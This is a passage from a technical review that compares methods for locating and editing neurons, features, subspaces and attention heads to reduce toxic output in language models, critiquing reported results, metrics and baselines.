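Shaik and colleagues also argue that no single neuron can be relied on to encode a concept, because dropout randomly switches neurons off during training. This is a reason to expect several neurons to share the encoding of a concept, but not to expect any of them to be erratic, since a trained neuron responds the same way each time the model processes the same text. Pochinkov and Schoots even suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialised. In Ma and colleagues' work on racial bias, pruning worked less well on prompts unlike those used to choose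 the neurons, which is better evidence that the right neurons to change depend on context.

### Detecting toxicity and generating it

A model has to recognise an insult to translate it, summarise it or object to it. If a neuron responds to insults and only helps with such tasks, damping it makes the model worse at understanding abuse without making its own output cleaner. A neuron can also promote slurs without being good at detecting insults. AUROC can't separate these cases because it measures only when a neuron responds, not how the response affects the output.

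The two roles overlap more than this suggests. A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, including text it is only reading. When it reads an abusive comment, it is also predicting how the comment might continue, so many of the neurons that respond to the comment may also help to produce abuse.

Shaik and colleagues' main evidence for separate roles is a comparison of layers. In models that generate text, layers about 60% to 80% of the way through separated toxic from non-toxic comments best, and the final layers did worse. Shaik and colleagues attribute the decline to the final layers specialising in generation. That explanation is plausible, but the results show only where clustering can detect toxicity, not which units cause toxic output.

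They also say that EigenShift preserves the model's ability to detect toxicity. This is partly true by design, because the edit comes after the last layer and leaves every earlier activation on a given text unchanged. But the model's output still has to pass through the edited matrix, and they didn't test whether the model could still classify abusive comments.

The strongest counterevidence is the random control by Suau and colleagues, in which damping neurons that detect toxicity well lowered toxicity, while damping random neurons hardly did. Detectors therefore affect what the model writes, at least as a group. But the control can't show how many of them recognise toxicity without helping to produce it, and leaving those undamped might reduce toxicity as much with less damage.

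### How EigenShift edits the output layer

The output matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the residual stream, which makes it 32,000 by 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. EigenShift splits it by singular value decomposition:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W\mathbf{x} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_i.$$

Each of the 4,096 components works rather like a neuron without an activation function. It measures how far the final vector $\mathbf{x}$ points along $\mathbf{v}_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and adds that much of $\mathbf{u}_i$, a list of scores for all the tokens. The method has five steps:

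1. Let the model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and use a classifier to mark the toxic tokens in its output.
2. For each toxic and non-toxic example, record the final vector $\mathbf{x}$ from which the model predicted the token.
3. For each component, compute the difference in average alignment, $\Delta_i = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{toxic}}(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{non-toxic}}(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$.
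4. Select the $k$ components with the highest $\Delta_i$.
5. Multiply their singular values by a factor $\alpha$ below 1 and rebuild the matrix.

Suppose a selected component adds 3 to a swearword's score. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it adds 1.5, and with $\alpha = 0$ it adds nothing.

Scoring neurons on the model's own output is better than scoring them while the model reads other people's comments. But $\Delta_i$ is still a difference between averages, so a component can score highly because it tends to be active before toxic words, even if it does little to produce them.

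The ranking, as the paper describes it, also has a flaw. Reversing both $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ leaves $W$ unchanged but flips the sign of $\Delta_i$, so that sign is arbitrary. The method would rank a component with a $\Delta_i$ of −5 last, even though it is as closely tied to toxic output as one with +5. Ranking by absolute value would fix this.

### EigenShift against AurA and zeroing

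Shaik and colleagues tested EigenShift on five models and re-ran the older methods themselves. Each cell in the first three columns of results gives the toxicity rate and then the perplexity on Wikipedia. The last two columns give a combined score they introduced in the same paper.

| Model | Unmodified | AurA | EigenShift | Score, AurA | Score, EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.1% / 6.2 | 3.6% / 19.3 | 4.7% / 9.8 | 43.7% | 60.4% |
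| Mistral-7B | 9.9% / 6.3 | 6.8% / 8.3 | 4.7% / 9.9 | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.8% / 22.1 | 8.1% / 20.6 | 8.0% / 22.0 | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| MPT-7B | 11.1% / 6.8 | 2.8% / 7.7 | 2.3% / 6.9 | 93.9% | 87.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 9.7% / 9.0 | 2.9% / 10.3 | 3.2% / 9.3 | 77.8% | 78.9% |

In the main result, on Llama 2, EigenShift cut toxicity by 58%, raised perplexity by 3.62 and scored 60.37%. Zeroing eliminated toxic output in the same model but raised perplexity to over 43,000 and scored 0.03%.

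The combined score is the harmonic mean of two numbers:

$$\mathrm{TPH} = \frac{2\,T\,Q}{T+Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1+|P|},$$

where $T$ is the proportional cut in toxicity and $P$ is the proportional change in perplexity. For EigenShift on Llama 2, $T$ is about 0.575 and $P$ is 0.58, so $Q$ is 0.63 and the score is 0.60. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a method can't score well by producing harmless gibberish.

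The formula penalizes increases in perplexity only lightly, though. A method that halves toxicity and doubles perplexity gets 0.5 for both parts, although a model whose perplexity has doubled is usually seriously damaged. The formula also penalizes a fall in perplexity, which slightly lowers AurA's score on GPT-2 XL.

The paper reports a higher score for AurA than for EigenShift on only one model, MPT-7B, where it describes the two methods as on par. AurA's higher score seems to come from an arithmetic error. The paper gives AurA's cut in toxicity as 99.75%, but a fall from 11.13% to 2.83% is a cut of 75%. Using 0.0283 in place of 2.83 reproduces the printed figure, so a fraction was probably mixed up with a percentage. AurA's corrected score is about 81%, which puts EigenShift ahead on all five models.

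Other problems with the comparison favour EigenShift. AurA raised Llama 2's perplexity to 19.3 here, but only to 8.0 when Suau and colleagues ran it. With their proportional rise in perplexity and the cut in toxicity reported here, AurA would score about 71% and beat EigenShift. This is only a rough check because it mixes numbers from two set-ups, but it shows that the ranking can depend on how AurA was re-run. The zeroing baseline also appears to change every neuron above 0.5, whereas Suau and colleagues tuned the number of neurons they zeroed, which gave Llama 2 a perplexity of 7.9.

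The EigenShift result also comes from an extreme setting. It uses $\alpha = 0$ and $k = 1{,}024$, which deletes a quarter of the output matrix's components. Halving these components rather than deleting them lowered toxicity only to 7.3%, with a perplexity of 6.8. Shaik and colleagues recommend starting with $\alpha = 0.9$. That setting left perplexity unchanged and toxicity at 9.0%.

Even the 58% reduction may be too high. Shrinking five components by a tenth seemed to lower toxicity from 11.1% to 9.3%, and deleting them gave 9.4%. Such a small edit should do almost nothing, so most of this drop probably comes from a difference in how the unmodified model was measured. With 9.3% as the baseline instead of 11.1%, the reduction would be about 49%.

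One of the paper's sample outputs calls its goal into question. Given a prompt about a criminal gang, the unmodified model wrote a news-style sentence about the rape of a girl, and EigenShift changed the crime to "assault". The paper presents this as a safer wording with the same intent. But the original sentence reported a crime and was not abusive, so the edit only made it less precise.

EigenShift also worked on larger models. On Llama 70B, it cut toxicity from 11.2% to 5.5%, while perplexity rose only from 4.5 to 4.7. In the five smaller models, accuracy on three MMLU subjects never fell by more than two points, but several of those models scored close to chance even before EigenShift was applied.

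### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder could address the worry that one neuron serves several purposes. It rewrites a residual-stream vector as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. Each direction, or feature, ideally represents one concept. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) applied existing autoencoders to GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B.

To find toxic features, they gave the model a string of profane and derogatory words and noted which features responded most strongly or responded to the most words. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant features by hand, which left three to eight per layer. This method is quick, but it is more likely to find features for swearwords than features for politely worded contempt.

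They either ablated the features or steered the model by subtracting a feature's direction. Constant steering subtracts the same amount at every token. Ablation lowered average toxicity on the challenge prompts by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, less than DPO did. Constant steering lowered it much more, to 0.11 in Gemma and close to zero in GPT-2 at the highest strength.

GPT-2's low score is misleading because a GPT-4o mini judge rated almost all of its output incoherent at steering strengths of 1.5 and above. Yet its scores on standard benchmarks barely moved, so stable benchmark accuracy is poor evidence that an edited model still produces coherent text. Gemma remained fluent. For constant steering, Goyal and colleagues report only the single feature that reduced toxicity most, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

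When the features used to steer Gemma came from a set of 65,000 instead of 16,000, its toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average, because one broad toxic feature had split into several narrow ones. Subtracting the narrow ones together reduced the gap to 0.01. Removing toxicity may therefore require changing a group of units, even when the features are interpretable.

Goyal and colleagues also checked whether a model keeps its knowledge of toxic language. They asked a steered, instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of swearwords and the harm that slurs do. They judged that it answered much as it had before steering, though it censored or garbled some of the words. The check is informal, but it comes closer to testing preserved understanding than anything in the EigenShift experiments.

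### Toxic subspaces

A subspace is a set of directions that a method treats as one unit. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* that earlier methods found directions that predict toxicity but don't necessarily cause it. They look instead for directions in which a small change to the final vector most affects the probability of a toxic word.

They let each model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and call a token toxic if masking it lowers the whole continuation's toxicity score by at least 0.5. For each toxic token $y$, they compute the gradient of its log probability with respect to the final vector. If $\mathbf{e}_u$ is the row of the output matrix that scores token $u$, this gradient is

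$$\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{e}_y - \sum_u p(u)\,\mathbf{e}_u.$$

They stack the normalised gradients, take the top 1,024 singular directions and remove a share $\beta$ of the final vector's component in that subspace:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} - \beta P\mathbf{x},$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace.

The gradient is the toxic word's scoring vector minus an average of all the scoring vectors, weighted by the model's predictions. Moving along the gradient changes the word's probability by construction, so the link between the two is causal in a narrow sense. But the gradient doesn't identify what earlier in the network made the word likely, and moving along it is close to applying a soft word filter.

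Singh and colleagues also argue that changing the final vector is a more restrained edit than changing the output matrix, but this doesn't distinguish their method from EigenShift. Multiplying EigenShift's selected singular values by $\alpha$ gives the matrix $W(I - (1-\alpha)P)$, which has the same effect as their formula with $\beta = 1-\alpha$. The two methods differ only in which directions they remove and how strongly.

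They re-ran EigenShift with its official code and tested DeTox, an earlier method that contrasts toxic and non-toxic text to find a toxic subspace in each layer. Each cell gives the Detoxify score as a percentage, then perplexity.

| Model | Unmodified | EigenShift | DeTox | Gradient subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4 / 7.7 | 34.6 / 11.6 | 34.8 / 8.9 | 31.4 / 9.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.9 / 13.4 | 44.8 / 25.5 | 42.3 / 16.0 | 36.2 / 15.3 |
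| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 / 30.0 | 54.9 / 30.0 | 24.5 / 33.5 | 53.9 / 30.2 |

EigenShift did worse here than in its original paper. On Mistral it cut toxicity by 31% and raised perplexity by 50%, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 69.6% to 66.3%. The gradient subspace lowered toxicity further on Mistral and GPT-J, with less damage.

Singh and colleagues attribute their method's failure on GPT-2 Medium to the model's limited capacity, but DeTox more than halved toxicity in the same model. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 Medium's residual stream has only 1,024 coordinates, so 1,024 independent directions cover all of it. The projection then shrinks the whole vector by a tenth, which hardly changes the ranking of words.

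They also tried applying the edit to Mistral only when a small classifier on the final vector predicted a toxic next token. Toxicity fell to 28.6 and perplexity was 8.6, both better than with the constant edit. Suau and colleagues had suggested such a conditional edit for AurA. Conditional editing also gives a practical reason to preserve a model's internal signals of toxicity, since they can trigger the edit.

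### Attention heads chosen by necessity and sufficiency

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, change attention heads instead of MLP neurons. They look for heads whose signal is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, which means that text would be toxic with the signal and non-toxic without it. For a head signal $Z$ and a toxicity label $Y$, the probability of necessity and sufficiency is

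$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z \neq z) \neq y,\; Y(Z = z) = y\big),$$

where $Y(Z = z)$ is the label that would result from setting the signal to $z$.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so the method estimates a lower bound. A small neural network summarises what the heads' outputs have in common, such as the topic. A linear model then predicts the toxicity label from that summary and one head's output. The method selects the heads with the highest estimates, such as 36 in Llama-3-8B, and shifts their outputs from values typical of toxic sentences towards those typical of non-toxic paraphrases.

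The main comparison is between heads chosen by necessity and sufficiency and heads chosen by how accurately a probe on each one classifies toxicity, with the same shift applied to both sets. Shifting the heads chosen by necessity and sufficiency gave lower toxicity in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. The largest gap was for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with human rewrites. Toxicity there was 0.456 originally, 0.435 with the probe-selected heads and 0.381 with the heads chosen by necessity and sufficiency. Many of the gaps are smaller than the reported variation between runs, but their consistency is some evidence that choosing heads by necessity and sufficiency helps. This method was also seven times faster than training the probes.

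People who blindly rated 60 outputs from Llama-3-8B found 23.3% less toxicity than in the original model, compared with 15.4% less for the probe-selected heads. The two methods' average ratings differ by only 0.019, or roughly one output in 50.

The selection still measures detection, with a correction for shared context, because its estimate comes from labelled sentences that the model reads. The word "causal" therefore overstates what the selection shows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may miss some shared influences, and they don't claim to have identified the model's full causal structure.

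In a further experiment, they fine-tuned 18 heads of Llama-3-8B to raise the heads' necessity and sufficiency scores, which should make their outputs more informative about toxicity. Without any steering, the toxicity of the model's output fell from 0.250 to 0.220. The drop is within the variation between runs, but if it replicates, a model's heads can become better at detecting toxicity while its output becomes less toxic.

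## How the three ways of locating toxic units differ

Vocabulary projection, learned masks and static localization can pick very different units in the same model. Projection selects a neuron by the words it promotes, static localization by the text it responds to, and a learned mask by how the model's predictions change when the neuron is removed. None of the main studies ran all three on one model, so a comparison has to start from what each method measures.

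### What each method needs

| | Vocabulary projection | Learned mask | Static localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Value vectors and token embeddings | Change in loss when a unit is partly cut | Activations on labelled text |
| Labelled text | None | Toxic and ordinary text | Toxic and non-toxic text |
| Training | None | The mask only | None |
| Unit | Neuron | Connection, neuron or weight | Mostly neurons |
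| Usual change | Zero ablation, or raising harmless neurons | Zero or mean ablation | Damping or deletion |
| Human judgement | Choosing toxic words or reading word lists | Choosing the texts, the graph and the loss | Labelling the texts |
| Cost at run time | None if written into the weights | Some for cut connections, none for deleted neurons | None if written into the weights |

Each method depends on someone's idea of toxicity, but at a different point. With projection, a person decides which words count as toxic. Li and colleagues trained their mask using Perspective's scores for 4chan posts, while AurA relies on the labels people gave the Jigsaw comments. The probe ranking that Lee and colleagues used is a hybrid, because labelled comments define a toxic direction and neurons are then ranked by how closely their value vectors match it.

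Of the three methods, only vocabulary projection assumes that a model's layers share a coordinate system with its output vocabulary. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies this assumption as the method's main limitation.

Learned masks can cover neurons as well as the connections that Li and colleagues masked. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) freezes a model and trains a mask to find neurons that hold private information. Its mask avoids most of the values between 0 and 1 that Li and colleagues had to round after training, because it stretches each value slightly beyond that range and then clips it. If the stretched range is −0.1 to 1.1, a value of 0.05 becomes −0.04, which is clipped to 0.

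### What "static" means

Papers use the word "static" in several ways, and two of them give opposite answers about AurA.

Lee and colleagues call a neuron's score for a word static because it depends only on the weights. *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?* (Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "static" to describe the locating step. It defines a static method as one that uses no forward or backward passes, and a dynamic method as one that observes how activations or outputs change with the input. By that definition, vocabulary projection is static and AurA is dynamic, because AurA has to run 2,500 comments through the model.

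Suau and colleagues instead use "static" to describe an intervention, in this case writing AurA's factors into the weights. They contrast this with a dynamic intervention, which would apply only when the model shows a particular behaviour. But the same paper also introduces AurA as a "dynamic conditioning method", apparently because each neuron gets its own factor.

Three separate questions are involved:

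| Method | Locates units without running the model? | Locates units without training? | Makes the same change for every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned mask | No | No | Yes, once trained |
| Static localization, such as AurA | No | Yes | Yes |

Other papers use "static" as a criticism. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) applies it to importance scores that don't capture how sensitive a neuron is to changes in the input. According to *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023), most static methods find only "value neurons", which contribute directly to a prediction, and miss the "query neurons" that activate them.

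In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call localization static if it relies on a snapshot of a model that will keep changing. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on various tasks and tracked which components mattered for each task during training. The important attention components changed a great deal, while the important MLP components stayed fairly stable. This suggests that a list of toxic MLP neurons would stay more accurate through further training than a list of toxic attention heads. But they didn't study toxicity, and the smallest component they tracked was a whole weight matrix, so the important neurons within an MLP could have changed without the results showing it.

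A fixed change can still affect each input differently. Damping a neuron removes a lot on tokens where it fires strongly and nothing where it is inactive. Conditional methods add a separate decision about whether to intervene. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which two of AurA's developers worked on, steers a model strongly only when a gate detects unwanted behaviour. The paper checks the gate against human markings of the toxic words in Civil Comments posts. Even within toxic posts, the gate ranked marked tokens above unmarked ones more often than chance in all three models tested, though the paper calls this preferential rather than exact localization.

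A gate can leave harmless text unchanged, as in Singh and colleagues' conditional edit, but it has to run alongside the model, and any abuse it fails to detect gets through.

### Three neurons

Suppose a model has three neurons:

- Neuron A promotes slurs but fires on only one token in 100,000, and never on the text used to locate toxic units.
- Neuron B fires strongly on toxic text but promotes harmless words.
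- Neuron C fires strongly on toxic text and promotes slurs.

| Neuron | Vocabulary projection | Learned mask | Static localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Selects it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| B | Leaves it | Depends on which words it promotes | Selects it |
| C | Selects it | Selects it | Selects it |

Projection treats neurons A and C alike because it uses only their value vectors. AUROC uses only the neurons' responses, so it treats B and C alike. The learned mask keeps A because A is silent, and cutting it would incur the penalty on cuts without changing the loss.

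Removing C makes the model less likely to produce a slur, as detoxification is meant to do. If C adds 3 to the slur's score when it fires, it multiplies the slur's unnormalised probability by about 20, and deleting C removes that boost. AurA would weaken the boost instead. With an AUROC of 0.85, C would keep 30% of its response, adding roughly 0.9 to the score and multiplying the unnormalised probability by about 2.5.

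Removing A has almost no effect on average toxicity, although it does prevent a rare slur that the other two methods would miss.

Removing B can make toxic words more likely. For example, a slur might have a probability of 10% and the harmless words B promotes a combined 40%. If deleting B halves the unnormalised probability of those harmless words, the total falls from 1 to 0.8 and the slur's probability rises to 12.5%. Whether a mask would cut B depends on the training text. If B promotes polite words that rarely appear in toxic posts, cutting it makes those posts easier to predict, so the mask keeps it. But toxic posts are also full of ordinary words such as "you" and "are", and if B promotes those, cutting it makes the posts harder to predict. The mask may then remove B without making the output less abusive.

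These are only B's direct effects. B could also be a query neuron, whose output later layers use as a signal that the text is hostile. Removing B might then keep C from firing and reduce toxicity after all. Neither B's word list nor its AUROC would show this, so the only way to find out is to remove B and see what the model writes.

### Why results from different papers can't be ranked

The published reductions look easy to compare. Geva and colleagues cut toxicity by 47%, Li and colleagues by 28% with 12 cuts, and Suau and colleagues by 44% on MPT-7B. But the experiments behind such figures differ in almost every respect:

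| Study | Model | Prompts | Classifier | What the score measures | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | 1,225 hardest | Perspective | Share of continuations above 0.5 | 17% |
| Lee and colleagues, probe vector | GPT-2 Medium | 1,199 hardest | Perspective | Average score | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, 12 cuts | GPT-2 Small | Toxic text | Detoxify | Average score | 2% |
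| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues | OPT-1.3B | 600 chosen to elicit toxicity | Detoxify | Share of outputs with any of six scores above 0.5 | 35% |
| Suau and colleagues, AurA | MPT-7B | 5,000 random | RoBERTa | Share of prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 tries | 6% |

The choice of score alone can change a result considerably. If every continuation has a 10% chance of being toxic and a method halves this to 5%, the share of toxic continuations falls by 50%. But the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 falls only from 93% to 72%, a reduction of 22%. If the chance per continuation falls from 1% to 0.5% instead, the chance of at least one in 25 falls by 47%. A method tested with this second score on hard prompts can therefore look much weaker than an equally good one tested on mild prompts.

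Most of these methods can lower toxicity further if the researcher accepts more damage to the model, so each figure reflects one possible trade-off between the two. A fair comparison would measure toxicity at the same perplexity, with the same model, prompts and classifier.

### Comparisons under one set-up

Most controlled comparisons for toxicity test how units are changed rather than how they are located. Suau and colleagues, for instance, zeroed and damped units from the same ranking. Their comparison shows that damping works better on MPT-7B, but not whether a different ranking would have worked better still.

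Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared ways of locating units. They averaged the embeddings of 24 words from a public list of offensive words, looked for the units whose weight vectors were closest in direction to that average, and zeroed the closest units in four OPT models. This search is close to vocabulary projection, but nobody has to read word lists. It also doesn't require running the model, and in related experiments on financial knowledge they used it on models with up to 176 billion parameters.

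Removing about 1% of units, chosen by their value vectors, lowered toxicity by more than 35%, while removing the same number of random units changed nothing. Choosing units by their key vectors had no significant effect. A neuron whose key resembles a slur responds to slur-like states, so this result supports selecting neurons by what they write rather than by what they respond to. However, it doesn't directly test AurA. AurA did reduce toxicity, and it measures responses to real comments, which depend on much more than a key's similarity to a few words.

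The damage also extended to ordinary text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, perplexity rose from 31.8 to 49.0 on the toxicity prompts and from 11.2 to 15.1 on Wikipedia. Loss per token therefore rose by 0.43 on the toxicity prompts and 0.30 on Wikipedia, so the increase on ordinary text was about two thirds as large. In OPT-6.7B, Wikipedia perplexity rose from 8.6 to 64.1. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread broad concepts over more units, or that an average of toxic words may be a poor search direction in them.

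The same search was more selective when used to remove facts. Zeroing the 2% of units whose keys were closest to "CEO" cut OPT-6.7B's accuracy at naming chief executives to 7% and left its knowledge of capital cities intact. Accuracy fell more on other tasks, including by about half on companies' stock tickers. A fact such as a chief executive's name may be easier to isolate than a tone.

The toxic units they found were mostly in early layers, unlike those that Lee and colleagues list. Both studies ranked value vectors, so ranking by value vectors rather than activations can't fully explain why studies disagree about where toxicity lies. The two studies also used different models and search directions.

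For attention heads, Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *CausalDetox*. Without any steering, they switched off the top heads of Llama-3-8B, ranked either by estimated necessity and sufficiency or by probe accuracy. With the necessity-and-sufficiency ranking, toxicity fell by 6.9% with 6 heads off, 10.0% with 12, 12.8% with 24 and 16.4% with 36, and perplexity stayed near its original value. With the probe ranking, the effects were unstable, and switching off 12 heads raised toxicity by 3.1%. As with neuron B, how well a head detected toxicity was a poor guide to whether it should be removed.

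The best comparison of trained masks with activation-based selection uses memorised text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes tests in which Chang and colleagues used several methods to find the neurons behind passages that a model had memorised. In one test, they had planted the passages by training a small set of weights, so they knew where the passages were stored. Trained masks did best, and one of them found a set of fewer than 0.5% of neurons whose removal cut recall of the memorised text by 60%. However, *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) points out that removing such neurons often affected other memorised passages too. Masks may also have less of an advantage with toxicity, which is a less exact target than a memorised passage.

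### Whether better locating gives better editing

It seems obvious that a more accurate location should lead to a better edit, but Das and colleagues found otherwise in GPT-2 XL. They used 1,298 prompts that scored as non-toxic but usually led to toxic text, and located the toxic behaviour by causal tracing:

1. Run the prompt normally and record all activations.
2. Add noise to the embeddings of the prompt's most toxic phrase, which makes the toxic next word less likely.
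3. Repeat the noisy run with one activation restored to its normal value, and measure how far the word's probability recovers.

If the probability is 0.40 normally, 0.05 with noise and 0.25 with one layer restored, that layer's effect is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. The effects were largest in the first six layers.

They then edited in a polite refusal with MEMIT, a method developed for changing facts.

| Layers edited | Toxic output | Perplexity on the prompts |
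|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.2 |
| One traced layer | 56.24% | 88.6 |
| One random layer, average of five runs | 47.53% | 88.1 |
| Several traced layers | 53.42% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.61% | 106.1 |

Editing several random layers greatly reduced harmful output, but partly because the model produced nonsense. In one sample, it got stuck repeating "provocative prompts", a phrase from the refusal it had been trained to give. This problem did not show up in the perplexity scores.

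Das and colleagues mention averaging over five runs only for single random layers, so the 28.61% may come from one random selection that happened to do well. The single-layer comparison is more reliable, and random layers did better there too, although the paper doesn't report how coherent the resulting text was.

GPT-3.5 rated coherence for the multi-layer edits on ten continuations of each of 100 prompts. Deletion, which was also tried, makes the toxic word less likely without supplying a replacement.

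| Change | Layers | Toxic output | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Random | 18.1% | 2.73 |
| Refusal | Random, from the first 15 | 27.3% | 3.19 |
| Refusal | Traced | 31.3% | 3.29 |
| Deletion | Random, from the first 15 | 19.4% | 3.69 |
| Deletion | Traced | 22.3% | 3.82 |

In this experiment, the type of change mattered more than its location. Switching from refusal to deletion at the traced layers lowered toxicity by 9 points and raised coherence by 0.53 points. Under deletion, the choice between traced and random early layers made a much smaller difference, improving one measure but worsening the other.

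One likely reason is that tracing shows where restoring a signal brings the toxic word back, but an edit can block the word anywhere between the prompt and the output, including in layers that had little to do with producing it. The experiment also concerns whole layers, so a poor result for tracing doesn't mean that choosing individual neurons carefully is pointless.

### An audit of neuron selectors

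In July 2026, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, published a direct test of how well different scores pick out important units. Their unit is one row of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer, and they zero rows without any retraining. They compared seven selectors:

- random scores
- the size of the weights
- Wanda, which combines weights with the size of their inputs
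- mean absolute activation
- layer-wise relevance propagation
- integrated gradients, which add up a model's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one
- a consensus of the last two

Their first test zeroes the 30% of rows that a selector ranks as least important. A good selector should do little damage. They also measured how similar each selector's ranking was when it used 8 text samples instead of 128, since researchers often treat a stable ranking as a reliable one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where a stability of 1 means identical rankings:

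| Selector | Stability | Perplexity after zeroing the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. A neuron's average activation is easy to measure consistently, but it is a poor predictor of whether the neuron can be removed without harming the model. Even the best selector left perplexity at 66, so none of them found a set of 30% of the rows that could be removed safely.

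The second test is closer to detoxification. Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that push a model towards complying with harmful requests but not with matching harmless ones, and zeroed them to make the model refuse. They penalised rows that matter to ordinary language. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three gradient- and relevance-based selectors raised refusal of requests involving hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matching harmless requests. Choosing rows by mean activation instead cut refusal of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%.

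This failure doesn't apply to AurA or selective pruning, which both compare two kinds of text. The mean-activation selector used the overall size of activations, without comparing harmful and harmless prompts. The audit did not test the most relevant activation-based competitor.

Its control is better than most. Random rows could fail just because they lie in the wrong layers, so Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows while keeping the number in each layer the same as in the selected set. The table shows refusal of harmful requests when relevance propagation chose the rows:

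| Type of request | Selected rows | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows within a layer clearly matters here, unlike the choice of layers in Das and colleagues' experiment. For hate, though, the benefit is smaller than the 54-point gap between the selected and random rows. The unmodified model already refused 48.8% of those requests, so the selected rows added only about 33 points. The rest of the gap is there because the random rows lowered the refusal rate.

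The successful edits raised wrongful refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a separate set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The edits for hate and crime also lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 22 to 34 points. For medical and legal requests, most selectors had to zero about 10% of all rows, which reduced mathematics scores to zero.

No selector was best in every comparison. Integrated gradients performed best in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, but on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, integrated gradients and relevance propagation each performed best in about half.

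The two methods also chose mostly different rows. Their top 1% overlapped by 3% to 6%, measured as shared rows divided by all the rows that either method chose, so only about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows on one list were also on the other. Yet zeroing either set made the model refuse. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are enough to produce it, but they don't claim that any one set is necessary.

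The evidence for redundancy comes from adding refusal, and removing toxicity may work differently. If toxicity is similarly redundant, two methods could select almost entirely different neurons and both be useful. Redundancy would also make removal harder, because the model could still produce toxic text through neurons that a method didn't select.
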